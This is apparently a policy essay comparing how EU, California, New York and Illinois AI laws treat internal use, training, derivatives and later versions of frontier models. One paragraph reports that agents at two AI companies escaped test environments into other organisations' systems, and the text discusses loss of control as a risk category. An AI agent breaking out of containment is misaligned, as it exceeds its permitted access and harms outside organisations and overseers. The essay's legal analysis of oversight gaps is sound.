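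OpenAI's use of four assessors creates a further difficulty. Even if each reports accurately on its own scope, a route to harm that crosses two scopes may go unexamined, as can happen when the components of a railway are assessed separately. Somebody has to compare the four agreements and look for gaps between their scopes. An assessor could do this only if OpenAI let it see the others' terms.

OpenAI's right to ask for delays could also leave readers with older evidence, though a delay of a few weeks may be reasonable while a company fixes a flaw that attackers could use.

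### Where EU law starts to apply

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the EU market, meaning it first makes the model available there. A model that only the developer's staff use may never be placed on the market.

The EU AI Act's boundary may include some models that a company has not released. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, to assess and reduce risks from the model's development as well as from its sale and use. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model, starting from the beginning of that run. If a company sells one version, its unreleased versions from the same run may therefore fall inside the boundary too. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction exempts models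 used for purely internal processes under certain conditions, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 and signed by both Anthropic and OpenAI, gives companies one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must consider four risks in every assessment: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Risk Reports leave out cyberattack as a category, but the company says it handles legal requirements beyond those reports in separate documents. Readers need both sets of documents to know what Anthropic has assessed, and the Risk Reports are the ones written for the public.

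A signatory also sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. This report is the closest thing in these laws to a safety case. The signatory must update it if something seriously undermines the report's reasoning, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code also requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators.

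The Act's treatment of research is now in dispute. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. According to an October article in The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the exclusion exempts such tests from the Act.

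The lawyers' reading is plausible because the tests were part of development and some of the models involved were not for sale. The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission either. The Act defines such testing as something a company sets up to gather data outside a laboratory, and these companies had meant to keep the agents inside one.

However, the exemption applies only before a model reaches the market. A company that switches off the safeguards of a model it already sells, and then tests it, would find the exemption harder to use. Article 55 also explicitly mentions development, which would have little effect if the exemption removed every risk that arises before release. One reading that might reconcile the two provisions is that a provider must deal with development risks once it has a model on the market, but the law leaves earlier research alone. That reading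 would still cover large companies most of the time, since they nearly always have some model on sale, though perhaps not the one that escaped.

The answer matters because the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also affects where companies draw their own boundaries. If pre-release tests are exempt, EU law has roughly the same gap as a safety case written for public release.

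### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the means to check the companies' claims. The aim is partly to learn enough about the risks to write better laws later.

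SB 53 addresses internal use more directly than the EU's Act does. A large developer must publish a framework that includes how it handles catastrophic risk from using its own models. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". The law exempts these summaries from California's public records rules, so the public can't demand them.

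SB 53 has a narrower trigger for its public report, which a developer must publish when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Making a model available to a third party counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Contractors who grade answers and outside laboratories that run tests seem to fall within that exception, so giving them access wouldn't require a public report. Their access can still contribute to catastrophic risk as the law defines it, because the definition includes a model's development, storage and use.

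The definition of catastrophic risk also settles most of the four exclusions discussed above. It requires a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

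The definition therefore covers cyberattacks by an unsupervised AI but seems to exclude a human hacker who uses AI as a skilled assistant. It probably also excludes an honest mistake, however many people it kills, because a mistake isn't an escape from control, a cyberattack or a crime like murder. Gradual undermining of human control doesn't fit because the definition is built around one incident. The company-wide reports have much the same gaps on mistakes and gradual loss of control. Anthropic deliberately uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with the statutory definition elsewhere, so its use of the term doesn't mark the same boundary as the law's.

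The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, drew a wider boundary in some respects. The bill counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, unless that use was reasonably necessary for training, developing or evaluating a model. It also covered some models distilled from frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It still gives developers less time to report safety incidents, 72 hours compared with 15 days in California.

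Illinois has gone further on checking compliance. According to Charnock and colleagues, its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. The auditor can establish whether a company followed its published framework, but may have no reason to ask whether the framework left out a threat.

The New York column below describes the bill of June 2025, because it drew the line in a different place from the law that followed:

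| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York's bill of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Probably covered if the model, or another version from the same training run, is on the market; disputed otherwise | Covered by the framework and by regular summaries to the state | Counted as deployment |
| Training | Providers must assess risks from development, but research before marketing is exempt | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk, but no public report until deployment | Excepted from deployment |
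| Derivatives | Outside modifiers rarely become providers | Modifiers are covered only if they use frontier-scale computing power themselves | Covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing |
| Later versions | Updated report, normally at least every six months for top models | New public report for each substantially modified version | Yearly review of the safety protocol |

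Coverage is weakest for derivatives, because California's rule, like the EU's, depends mainly on how much computing power the modifier uses. New York's bill came closest to covering distillation, but its $5 million cost threshold would have excluded any student model that cost less than that to train.

Anthropic's Model 2 shows how much the choice of trigger can matter, assuming the model is large enough for all these laws to apply. Under New York's original bill, Anthropic would have needed a written safety protocol before its staff could use the model for ordinary work. In California, it has to send the state a summary of any risk assessment it makes of that use, but the public can't obtain the summary. In the EU, its duties may depend on whether Model 2 came from the same initial training run as a model Anthropic sells there, and outsiders don't know whether it did. None of the three would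 have given the public an account of the model's risks while it stayed inside the company. The public could read one in August because Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing Risk Reports, but Anthropic can change that policy.
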